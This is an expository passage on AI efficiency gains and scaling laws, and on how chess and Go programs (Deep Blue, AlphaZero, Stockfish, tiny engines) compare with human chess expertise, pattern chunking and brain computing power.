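Gundlach's group tested known improvements one at a time. A 2024 analysis, also led by Anson Ho, had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the team could account for very little of that gain. Most individual changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings together predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but combining the changes produced only a 7.9-fold reduction, so some of the savings overlapped.

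Better data may explain more of the progress than better network designs. The Dwarkesh Podcast's researchers took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with every combination. At their largest budget, the 2025 data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold and the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. They conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But multiplying the two savings gives 44-fold, while the combined saving was only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The two kinds of gain may overlap more than the researchers conclude, or the estimates may be noisy.

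*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews such estimates. Its author's best guess is a tenfold improvement each year once the later stages of training are included. He thinks much of this improvement comes from better data, and he calls the evidence shoddy.

| Source | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
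| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on many tests | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known changes from 2012 to 2023, projected to large models | 2.1-fold |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Public data and recipes in small models | 1.57-fold |

Compute still seems to have contributed more to the leading models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a factor of nearly 5,000 to growth in training compute and a factor of 7.5 to improvements that all developers share. Developers' private methods and choices also matter, since the compute needed to reach the same capability differed by as much as 61-fold.

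### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach's small-model result may be lower than other estimates because the advantage of a better design grows with the level of performance required. Before 2017, a leading design for language was the LSTM, which reads text one fragment at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer can look back directly at any earlier fragment. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

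The gap grows because the two designs have different exponents, so no fixed multiple of compute makes up for the weaker one. Suppose avoidable error is proportional to C^−0.08 for the weaker method and C^−0.10 for the stronger one, where C is compute, and the two errors are equal at one unit of compute. To match the stronger method at 10,000 units, the weaker one needs 100,000, or ten times as much. To match it at 100 million, the weaker one needs 10 billion, or a hundred times as much.

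The team's figures, projected to the compute budgets of 2023, give a total improvement of 3,360-fold, most of it from replacing the LSTM. For a small training run of 10^16 operations, the total is only about 20-fold. The projection extends far beyond the experiments, which used models with fewer than 30 million parameters and budgets around 100,000 times smaller than those of 2023. Epoch AI's author calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. The team acknowledges that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

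The effect of most design changes doesn't grow with scale. The team found almost the same exponent for an early transformer and a modern one. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares five recent transformer variants with the standard design at three matched compute budgets, and the best had a prediction error only 1.2% to 1.4% lower at each. Because researchers can't tell in advance which changes will matter more at scale, *ArchSpace* (2026) recommends testing every new design at five compute budgets, the largest 100 times the smallest.

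These results complicate the claim that a brain's size could make up for a simple learning method. The method would have to keep improving up to that size, and some methods improve much more slowly than others. But some methods might work well only in very large networks, as Raman and O'Leary suggested, and a researcher with a small computer might never discover them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the similar point that researchers limited to small training runs might develop algorithms suited to that scale, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

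The better method also doesn't have to be more complicated. A transformer is arguably no harder to describe than an LSTM, which uses several gates to control its memory. The transformer's advantage comes from making good use of a lot of parallel computing, which a brain also has.

### Why oversized networks are easier to train

Extra parameters can also help when a smaller network could already hold the solution, as redundant connections do in the theory described earlier. In a small network, few settings of the parameters solve the task, and training can get stuck at a poor setting that no small change improves. A larger network usually has many more good settings and more ways to improve a poor one.

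A larger network also has more chances of a lucky start. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which treats a large network as a collection of many smaller ones with random starting weights. If one in a thousand of these suits the task, a network containing 100 of them has about a 10% chance of including a good one, while a network containing 10,000 almost certainly does. Frankle and Carbin trained networks, removed most of the connections, reset the rest to their starting weights, and trained again. Networks less than a fifth of the original size often did as well as the full network, but they did worse when given new random weights.

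A better design can provide some of the same benefits as a larger network. Teney and colleagues found signs that their tuned curves made good settings easier to reach and gave the networks more useful circuits before training.

A network may therefore need more connections to learn a skill than to use it afterwards. Developers exploit this through distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger language model's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took only 3% of the larger model's compute, though that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model itself.

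The same could be true of brains. If so, a machine that copied only the finished skills might need fewer parameters than a brain has synapses.

A network that is easy to train can still do poorly on new examples. Without altered copies of the training images to learn from, the plain image networks overfit and did poorly on the test. Large networks need either plenty of data or some other guidance about which patterns will hold for new images.

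### Learning from much less data

This need for data is the biggest difference between these experiments and human learning. A person who heard or read 200 words a minute for ten hours every day would take in fewer than 900 million words in 20 years. The 2019 text collection in the Dwarkesh Podcast's comparison is several times as large, at about 9 billion word fragments, and current language models train on trillions. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcast's host, Patel (2026), doubts that developers have made much progress in getting models to learn from fewer examples. He thinks they have mostly found more and better data.

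The scaling formula shows why a large brain doesn't automatically solve this problem. As a network grows, the parameter term, A / N^α, can shrink almost to nothing, but the data term, B / D^β, stays the same, so extra parameters can make up for only some missing data. If the two terms start out equal, removing the first allows the second to double without increasing the total error. With the plain networks' data exponent of 0.35, this means that even a network with unlimited parameters would need at least about a seventh of the original data to match the original error.

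If brains followed the same formula, their huge number of synapses couldn't explain how people learn language from so few words. Brains would need a smaller B or a larger β, which in these experiments came from better methods and structure. The image results are consistent with this, since built-in structure made the most difference when training images were scarce.

But the formula describes networks trained on large amounts of data with one particular procedure. Brains may learn by a different rule, and children choose much of their own experience by looking, reaching and asking questions. A child also starts with whatever evolution has built in, while most of these networks start with random weights. Experiments with artificial networks can show what extra size achieves when examples are plentiful, but they can't determine which of these differences lets a person learn from so few examples.

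## How chess and Go programs came to play well

Board games don't have this shortage of examples, because a program can play against itself as often as its developers can pay for. Success is also easy to measure. Yet the first programs to beat the best chess players had learned very little. They relied on fast hardware and on chess knowledge that programmers had written into them.

Elo ratings turn game results into a measure of strength. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect an average score per game of

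1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. A rating depends on who else is in the same pool of players, so ratings from different websites or tournaments are only roughly comparable.

### Search and evaluation

A traditional chess program searches through possible sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function. A basic evaluation function gives 1 point for each pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then subtracts the opponent's total.

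Suppose White has two moves to choose from. Black has three replies to the first, which would leave White ahead by 3, 1 or 2 points. Black will pick the one that is worst for White, so the first move is worth 1. The program then turns to White's second move and finds a reply that leaves White 2 points behind. That move is worth −2 at best, which is already worse than the first move, so the program can skip Black's other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the move the search selects.

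A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking d half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) leads to 35^d final positions. Pruning saves the most when the program tries the best moves first, because it then needs to examine only one strong reply, instead of all 35, to show that a move is bad. With this ordering, the number of final positions falls to 2 × 35^(d/2) − 1 when d is even. The table shows how long each search would take at 200 million positions a second.

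| Half-moves ahead | Positions without pruning | Time | Positions with ideal pruning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 9 seconds | 85,749 | under 0.001 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 hours | 3 million | 0.015 seconds |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 160 days | 105 million | 0.5 seconds |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 535 years | 3.7 billion | 18 seconds |

Searching one half-move deeper multiplies the work by 35 without pruning, and by about 6 on average with ideal pruning. Real programs save less because they have to estimate which moves are best, usually from a shallower search.

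A better evaluation function can replace some of the search. If a bishop is trapped and will be lost in five moves, a program that only counts pieces has to look five moves ahead to detect the loss. A program with a rule about trapped pieces can detect it immediately. But each rule takes time to apply, which leaves less time for search.

### Programs with hand-written knowledge

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, used 30 connected computers containing 480 special chess chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. Its designers tried to include every rule for evaluating positions that they could find in chess books, and added others to cover known weaknesses of computer play. The evaluation function had thousands of features, each with an adjustable weight.

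Later programs ran on ordinary computers but had a similar design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading free program. Its evaluation function added up weighted scores for features such as pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish followed an exchange of pieces to its end before scoring the position. It used other rules to decide which moves to examine first and which to examine less deeply or skip. It could also use a book of openings and tables of perfect play for endings with six or, in some cases, seven pieces.

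Much of this complexity exists to save time. A computer with unlimited speed would need no evaluation function, because a few lines of code could follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and play perfectly. But Deep Blue would have needed around 10^29 years just to visit each legal position once.

### Go and learning from self-play

This approach worked poorly in Go. After each player has made one move, there are 400 possible positions in chess but about 130,000 in Go, and nobody had managed to write an evaluation function that judged Go positions well. In 2006 programmers made progress with Monte Carlo tree search, which then scored a position by playing many partly random games from it and averaging the results. DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks that had learned to suggest moves and judge positions, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players,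 4–1. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, dropped nearly all the hand-written knowledge and used the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The search concentrates on moves that have a high probability or have led to good positions so far, but also tries moves it has rarely visited. The program then plays the move the search visited most often.

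Training started with random parameters. AlphaZero played against itself, running 800 simulated continuations before each move, and the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, π is each move's share of the search's visits, p is the probability the network gave that move, and θ stands for all the parameters. If the network predicted 0.2 and its side won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term trains the network to suggest the moves that the search preferred, so the next search starts from better suggestions. The last term discourages very large parameters.

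This procedure is short, but running it took an enormous amount of computing. For chess, 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips generated 44 million games in nine hours, while another 64 trained the network. Four of the 5,000 chips would have needed more than a year to generate the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The conditions were not ideal for Stockfish, which had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, a small amount for a program running on 64 processor threads.

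AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish in that match, 80,000 a second against 70 million, but it did more computing. Silver's team describes its more selective search as arguably more "human-like". *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of AlphaZero's network as 27.6 million parameters. The network is convolutional, so it reuses most of them at each of the 64 squares, which takes roughly 3.5 billion operations per position, or 280 trillion a second. Each of Stockfish's threads examined about a million positions a second, which leaves only a few thousand processor cycles per position. By this estimate, AlphaZero did several hundred times as much arithmetic as Stockfish.

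Alpha-beta search takes the best or worst score at each step, so one badly misjudged position can determine the program's move. AlphaZero averages the evaluations of many positions, which lets some of the network's errors cancel out. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is why a neural network works well with this kind of search.

### Choosing a move without search

Ruoss's team tested how well a network could play chess without searching. They took positions from 10 million games played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move for a twentieth of a second each. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict these evaluations. To play, the network scores each legal move and the program picks the highest-scoring one.

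The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. Against other programs its rating was only 2,299. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions while programs play on, people and programs rarely play each other, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When several moves looked completely winning, the network sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among those moves.

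The network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the positions had appeared in its training data, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. It had learned a compressed and imperfect version of what Stockfish had found by searching.

Playing without search can still take a lot of computation. The large transformer processes 79 symbols for each of about 30 legal moves, so choosing one move takes roughly 1.3 trillion operations. AlphaZero uses about 1.4 trillion when its search is limited to 400 simulations. In the researchers' own tournament, AlphaZero scored 2,470 with this limit, and the transformer scored 2,299. AlphaZero scored 1,992 when it used only its value network and did no search beyond comparing the available moves. The two networks learned in different ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a small network with search did better than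 a network ten times as large without it, using about the same amount of arithmetic.

The number of layers mattered too. Among small networks with the same number of parameters, those with 8 or 16 layers solved about 80% of a set of puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 layers solved 55% and 41%. Networks with 32 layers did no better than those with 8 or 16. This fits the earlier argument that some calculations must be done in sequence, although each layer does not necessarily correspond to a move of lookahead.

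### Chess in four kilobytes

A strong chess program can also be extremely small. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* reports on a tournament for programs of at most 4,096 bytes, about as many characters as two pages of a novel. One leading entrant was 4ku. According to Masaitis's announcement of *4ku 2.0*, version 1.1 was rated 2,552 on a widely used computer chess list, and version 2.0 was about 159 points stronger in a 3,000-game test.

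The limit of 4,096 bytes is slightly misleading for this program. According to kz04px's page for *4ku*, the small version is compressed source code that the computer unpacks and translates into machine instructions at launch, so it depends on much larger software already installed. Masaitis's *4k.c* doesn't have this problem because it is a finished program, with the same size limit, that needs no outside software libraries and no translation at launch.

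The four designs combine search, hand-written rules and learned knowledge in very different proportions:

| Program | Where its chess knowledge is | Positions examined | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Thousands of hand-tuned features | 200 million a second | Beat the world champion |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 27.6 million learned parameters | 80,000 a second | Beat Stockfish 8 by 28 wins to none |
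| Ruoss and colleagues' network (2024) | 270 million learned parameters | About 30 moves per turn, with no search | 2,895 against people, 2,299 against programs |
| 4ku 1.1 | Part of a 4,096-byte program | Probably around a million a second on one processor core | 2,552 against programs |

### Separating hardware from software

Thompson and colleagues collected ratings for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and compared them with the computing power the programs used. Programs with ten times the computing power were rated 242 Elo points higher on average, which gives an expected score of about 80% against the lower-rated program. For Go programs since 1990, the difference was 246 points. Differences in computing power accounted statistically for 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs, but only 49% among Go programs.

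The chess result probably overstates hardware's contribution. Programs with more computing power were usually newer and had better methods, and this calculation can't separate the two effects. It attributes about 34 of the 37.6 points that chess programs gained each year to growth in computing power, which would leave little for six decades of software improvements. Thompson and colleagues argue that controlled experiments support a causal effect, and they cite the Deep Blue team's estimate of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. This evidence supports a large hardware effect, but not the conclusion that software contributed only 12%.

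Running modern software at old speeds is a better test. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 experiment, played 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8 and slower versions of itself, which could examine fewer positions per game, along with older programs for calibration. Stockfish's rating fell to 2,850, about the same as Kasparov's, at the speed of a 486 desktop processor from 1994. Better software could therefore have matched the world champion on an ordinary computer three years before Deep Blue did it with a supercomputer. The experiment estimates that newer software needs 100 to 1,000 times less computing power to play at the same strength.

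The experimenter did not run the program on a real 486, and gave the slower versions more memory than such a machine would have had. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, still gives an estimate of about 3,000 for a typical 1997 desktop computer. A forum discussion, *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, gives an independent estimate of 2,900 to 2,950 for a later Stockfish on a slow Pentium. These figures could be off by a hundred points or more without changing the conclusion that software improved a great deal.

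Modern programs might simply suit modern computers better, so it also matters how an old program performs on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the old program Rebel 6 ran on a fast computer and still lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish. If the games were independent, that implies a rating gap of at least about 1,000 points, although the extra software needed to run Rebel may have slowed it down.

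The gain from extra search also shrinks as the amount of search increases. When one program played against itself, doubling the number of positions searched per move from 8,000 to 16,000 added 237 points, while doubling it from 2 million to 4 million added 79. A single figure for the gain from ten times more computing power is therefore only an average over the range that researchers tested.

Neural programs lose more strength on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on AlphaZero's method, would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium, but Stockfish 8 would need only half as much computing power for the same rating. Some networks wouldn't fit in an old computer's memory. The better design therefore depends on the machine, and a method that works best on modern chips might have looked unpromising to a programmer in 1994.

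### Spending on training instead of search

A program can use computing power before the game or during it. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far one can replace the other in Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and had them all play each other.

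Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until play approached perfection. On the 9 × 9 board, it also let a program reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the computation during the game. At this rate, a program that needs to examine 225 positions per move could play as well by examining one after 100 times as much training. Training is done once but search is repeated on every move, so heavy training makes more sense for a program that will play many games.

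The pattern seems to hold for other small games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for Connect Four and Pentago. But the exchange rate may not hold for chess, where an unfamiliar position can depend on a long forced sequence that the network has not learned to handle, however much it has trained.

The larger a program's network is, the less often the program can use it in a given time. According to *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to 100 times as large, if results from small games apply to chess and Go. But with a network that large, the program would examine far fewer positions per second and might lose much of its advantage in games with a time limit.

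### The strongest programs in 2025 and 2026

The leading chess programs now mix the older and newer approaches. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but a neural network has replaced its hand-written evaluation function. A move changes only a few squares, and the network is designed so that the program can update most of its earlier calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish's developers first trained such networks on evaluations from an older version of the program, so the networks learned some of its hand-written knowledge.

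On 19 April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3,652 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists and Leela 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Stockfish's fast search with a small network was still ahead of Leela's slower search with a larger one, at least under that list's conditions.

Networks that choose moves without search have also improved. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents a network from Leela's developers that can recognise a trapped piece or a defensive position that the opponent can't break through, both of which often require long lookahead. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's transformers outperform their own at a similar size with less computation, because the designers adapted them to chess. Built-in structure still helps here, even with hundreds of millions of parameters and plenty of data. *Tracing the Thought of a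 Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes another Leela network as playing at grandmaster level without search. Part of the evidence is a 5–0 win against one player rated above 2,100, which is well below grandmaster strength.

General-purpose language models are much weaker. *How Reasoning Evolves* states that none was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. Ruoss's team tested an older language model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had a rating of 1,755 against other programs. It is vastly larger than 4ku, but most of what it learned has nothing to do with chess.

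### What determines how complicated a program is

Fast hardware is part of the reason 4ku can be so small. If a tenfold drop in speed lowers a program's rating by roughly 170 to 240 points, a computer 100 to 1,000 times slower would lower 4ku's by about 350 to 700 points, to the level of a good club player. A programmer in the 1990s who wanted grandmaster strength on such a machine would have needed a better evaluation function, a more selective search, or special chips like Deep Blue's.

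The required playing strength matters just as much. The chess blog Chessengeria notes that Stockfish 15.1 takes up 613 times as much space as 4ku 2.0. The blog probably counted the ordinary version of 4ku, which is larger than 4,096 bytes. Stockfish's neural network takes up much of the extra space. A simple program can find most good moves with enough search, but beating other programs that also find them requires more accurate evaluation and more efficient search.

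A program that learns can hold most of its complexity in its parameters rather than its code. At two bytes per parameter, AlphaZero's network would fill about 55 megabytes, more than 13,000 times the limit for the smallest chess programs. DeepMind's researchers wrote a learning procedure, a search method and the rules of each game, and training set the parameters. Another team with enough chips could produce a similar network from the same short description. The length of the handwritten code is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge the finished program contains.

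## What game-playing programs show about human thinking

Since equally strong play can come from a few kilobytes of code or from millions of learned parameters, a program is an odd standard for judging how complicated a human player's thinking is. People have used programs that way all the same. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Programs that play chess well are complicated, or examine many thousands of positions a second.
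2. People can also play well, although they examine at most a few positions a second.
3. Human thinking must therefore be at least as complicated as these programs, or work in a completely different and far more efficient way.

In Mind Matters' *Is AlphaZero Actually Superior to the Human Mind?*, computer engineer Eric Holloway argues that the human mind is more efficient than AlphaZero. He notes that AlphaZero evaluates 63,000 moves a second, while a person manages a couple at most. He thinks AlphaZero "would completely flounder" with only a person's processing power, so the mind must be doing something "totally different and extraordinarily more efficient".

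The conclusion needs two more assumptions. One is that equally good players need equally complicated methods. The other is that the number of positions a player examines is a good measure of how much processing the player does. Experiments on human players give reasons to doubt both.

### What masters see on a chessboard

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who published his first results in 1946, looked for differences in how chess masters and weaker players think. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), he found that masters looked about as far ahead as weaker players and considered about as many moves, or perhaps fewer. But masters examined mostly good moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones.

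De Groot did find a large difference in memory. After looking at an unfamiliar position for five seconds or less, masters and grandmasters could put about 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares.

Chase and Simon repeated this experiment with a master, a strong amateur (rated Class A in the American system) and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds before a partition hid it, then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The researchers also scattered the pieces of some positions at random. The table shows the average number of pieces each player placed correctly on the first attempt.

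| Type of position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game, 24 to 26 pieces | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Endgame, 12 to 15 pieces | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Random placement | under 4 | under 4 | under 4 |

The master did worse than de Groot's masters, probably because some positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and he complained that he couldn't make sense of those. On nine calmer positions he placed 81% of the pieces correctly, while the Class A player placed 49% and the beginner 33%. He recognised four of the nine games but did hardly any better on those (83%) than on the others (79%), so he wasn't just remembering famous games.

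The results with random boards suggest that masters don't have better memories in general. Chase and Simon propose that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they call chunks, and remembers each group as a single item. If short-term memory has room for about five items, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing about four pieces in each item.

The researchers timed the pauses between one piece and the next as the players put them down, to find where one chunk ended and another began. They also had the players copy positions that stayed in view, assuming that a player takes in one chunk with each glance. In both tasks, players placed most pieces within about two seconds of the previous one. The researchers took the occasional longer pauses to mark the boundaries between chunks.

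Three players is a small sample, and later work changed some details. *Expert Chess Memory* reports a replication that found similar timings, but its masters used substantially larger chunks than the 1973 master did. Later experiments also found that strong players have a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a random arrangement sometimes contains a familiar group by chance.

### How many patterns a master stores

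The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) compares this to the vocabulary of a college-educated person. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this estimate was too high. If players remember a pattern as a relation, such as a bishop attacking a knight that a pawn defends, one chunk could cover both colours and many places on the board, and a master would need far fewer chunks.

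To test whether chess players store only the relations between pieces, Gobet and Simon swapped the left and right sides of the board. The swap leaves every attack and defence intact, so players who store only relations should remember the mirrored position as well as the original. Gobet and Simon first tried the swap on a computer model that learned chunks from several thousand grandmaster positions. For each position, the model picked 20 squares at random, looked at the pieces within two squares of each, and stored any new pattern. It stored up to 70,000 entries.

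Averaged over the stages of its learning, the model recalled 65% of the pieces in normal positions and 53% in positions with left and right swapped. Gobet and Simon then tested 25 human players, including five masters, and found that they also remembered reflected positions less well. This supports the idea that chunks include the pieces' locations, which makes sense because location affects what pieces can do. In one of their examples, a bishop defended by a pawn controls nine empty squares in one part of the board but only one in another.

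The figure of 50,000 is only a rough estimate. Gobet and Simon tested extreme versions of both views, and they accept that players may store some patterns with locations and others without. Their model also stored only where the pieces stood, but a player has to know how to respond to a position.

Even so, the estimate suggests that this part of a master's knowledge is fairly small. There are 12 kinds of chess piece, counting black and white separately, and 64 squares, so recording one piece and its place takes about 10 bits. At five pieces per chunk, 50,000 chunks would take 2.5 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. That is far less than the 55 megabytes in AlphaZero's network. Also storing what each pattern means and which moves to consider could take many times more space.

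The model's learning procedure is also very simple. As the model stored more patterns, its recall of positions improved, closely following the logarithm of the number stored. But remembering a position is much easier than playing it well. CHUMP, a related program that chooses moves by recognising patterns instead of searching, plays mediocre chess, according to an article in The Conversation.

### How far people look ahead

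Simon and his colleagues believed that recognising patterns usually reduces a player's search to fewer than a hundred positions, while Deep Blue could examine 36 billion in three minutes. But recognition doesn't replace search altogether. In *Pattern recognition makes search possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) hold that stored patterns guide a player's search.

Limiting chess players' thinking time helps show how much their strength depends on search. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* analyses a top grandmaster's results in simultaneous games against about half a dozen grandmasters. He had much less time for each move than in a tournament, but he played only slightly worse. This suggests that his strength came mostly from recognition. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later studied grandmasters' errors in fast and slow games and argued that search matters more than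 this explanation implies. Gobet disputed their reading of the data in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*.

Chess is too complex for researchers to predict an individual player's moves accurately. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, far too many to memorise.

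Researchers built a computer model of how a person chooses a move. The model scores a position by counting useful arrangements of pieces, then searches ahead along the most promising line of play and drops poor alternatives. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random errors to its scores and overlooks some arrangements. The researchers adjusted the model's settings to fit each player, and it correctly predicted 41% of the moves it had not seen, well above chance. They compared it with 22 alternative models and found that it needed the search to predict people's choices. The squares the model examined also partly matched where players looked.

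Thirty people then played five sessions, and their ratings rose by an average of 90 points. The model's estimate of how far they planned ahead increased by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all. The researchers attribute 36 points of the improvement to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. The players did not get better at judging how much each arrangement was worth. Planning also became deeper with practice among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games on a phone app, but their judgment improved too.

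The model estimated that players planned four to six moves ahead, more than the players reported and more than earlier studies had found. The estimate is high partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. A more sensible stopping rule gives a lower estimate, which still rises with practice. Players who had 20 seconds for each move planned further ahead than those who had five, but they played no better, perhaps because they also overlooked more.

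Skilled players were also better at remembering the particular arrangements that the model uses to judge positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that faster recognition lets players evaluate more positions in the same time, and so plan further. If so, the dispute over whether experts rely on recognition or search is partly mistaken, since better recognition also improves search. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) call the study a contribution to an important debate but note that the game is relatively simple. Chess masters have many more patterns to learn, so recognition could explain a larger share of the difference between them and amateurs.

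### How much work goes into each position

People examine far fewer positions than programs, but their brains don't necessarily do less work. The Conversation puts a person's upper limit at three to five positions a second. At five positions a second, the earlier estimate of 1.5 × 10^14 synaptic events a second for the whole brain works out to 30 trillion events per position. AlphaZero's network uses about 3.5 billion operations per position. Even if only a hundredth of the brain were working on the game, it would have about 86 times as many synaptic events per position as AlphaZero has operations.

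At 63,000 positions a second, AlphaZero performs some 220 trillion operations a second, while the whole brain has about 150 trillion synaptic events each second. This comparison is very rough, because a synaptic event is not equivalent to one arithmetic operation, but it shows that Holloway's figures can't establish that the brain is more efficient. A person may look at few positions because the brain does a great deal of processing on each one, as does the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search.

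It isn't clear what counts as examining one position when a person thinks about chess. The Conversation gives the example of an endgame in which White's king has to walk around a wall of blocked pawns. A person can grasp this plan as a single idea, but a program would have to look 20 half-moves ahead to find the advantage, and there are about 10 trillion possible continuations after 15 half-moves.

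The number of continuations overstates how hard the problem is for a program, because most of them lead to the same few positions. Two kings have at most 4,032 arrangements on a board of 64 squares. If the pawns stay where they are, a program that stores the positions it has already examined can skip nearly all the repetition. Counting positions, however, misses much of what the human player has worked out.

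Human players do seem to learn more efficiently. AlphaZero generated 44 million training games for chess. Someone who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000, about 600 times fewer. But people also learn from books, coaches and other players' games, and they come to chess already knowing how to plan and compete, while AlphaZero starts with only the rules. The difference is real, but we can't infer from it how complicated human thinking is during a game.

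### Why a complicated program doesn't need a complicated rival

Equally good players don't need equally complicated methods. One reason is that programmers often write complicated code to make up for slow hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the example of programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached about 10 million instructions a second, these programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. When computers passed 100 million instructions a second, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The best later programs relied entirely on learning from data.

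In his essay on Edge, Moravec describes the same trade-off for human-level intelligence. A program that reproduced the brain's functions more abstractly would need less computing power, but efficient methods would be harder to find. He considers it possible that existing computers could run such a program and that writing it would take "lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses". A brain with vast parallel resources would not need such efficient methods and could use one that would be too wasteful for a slow computer.

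The complexity of a program also depends on which opponents it has to beat. Stockfish is so large partly because it has to beat other programs, which no human player can do. The 4,096-byte programs are a better guide to how complicated a method human-level chess requires.

A learned skill can also be much more complicated than the procedure that produced it, as AlphaZero's skill is. A master's chunks might come from years of applying a simple rule for remembering familiar groups. The number of chunks would then reflect how much the master had practised, not how complicated the learning rule was.

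Moravec's essay *ripples and puddles*, copied on organism.earth, describes similar cases outside chess, in which early programs used huge searches to match what people do by other means. One program, from 1956, found proofs about as well as a novice human logician. Another used large searches and coordinate calculations to match the visual intuition of a fair human geometer. The geometry program's success was not evidence that human geometers work through thousands of coordinates.

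### Deep Blue's power and the brain's

Moravec also compared Deep Blue's computing power with the brain's, measuring both in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He put the brain at 100 million MIPS by estimating the computing power needed to match the retina and scaling it up to the size of the whole brain. Deep Blue's specialized chips worked through chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would have, which is about one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain.

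Moravec explains the near-equal match by suggesting that Garry Kasparov could apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" with 1/30 efficiency. He adds in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) that hardly anyone else could do this. He takes the result as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power.

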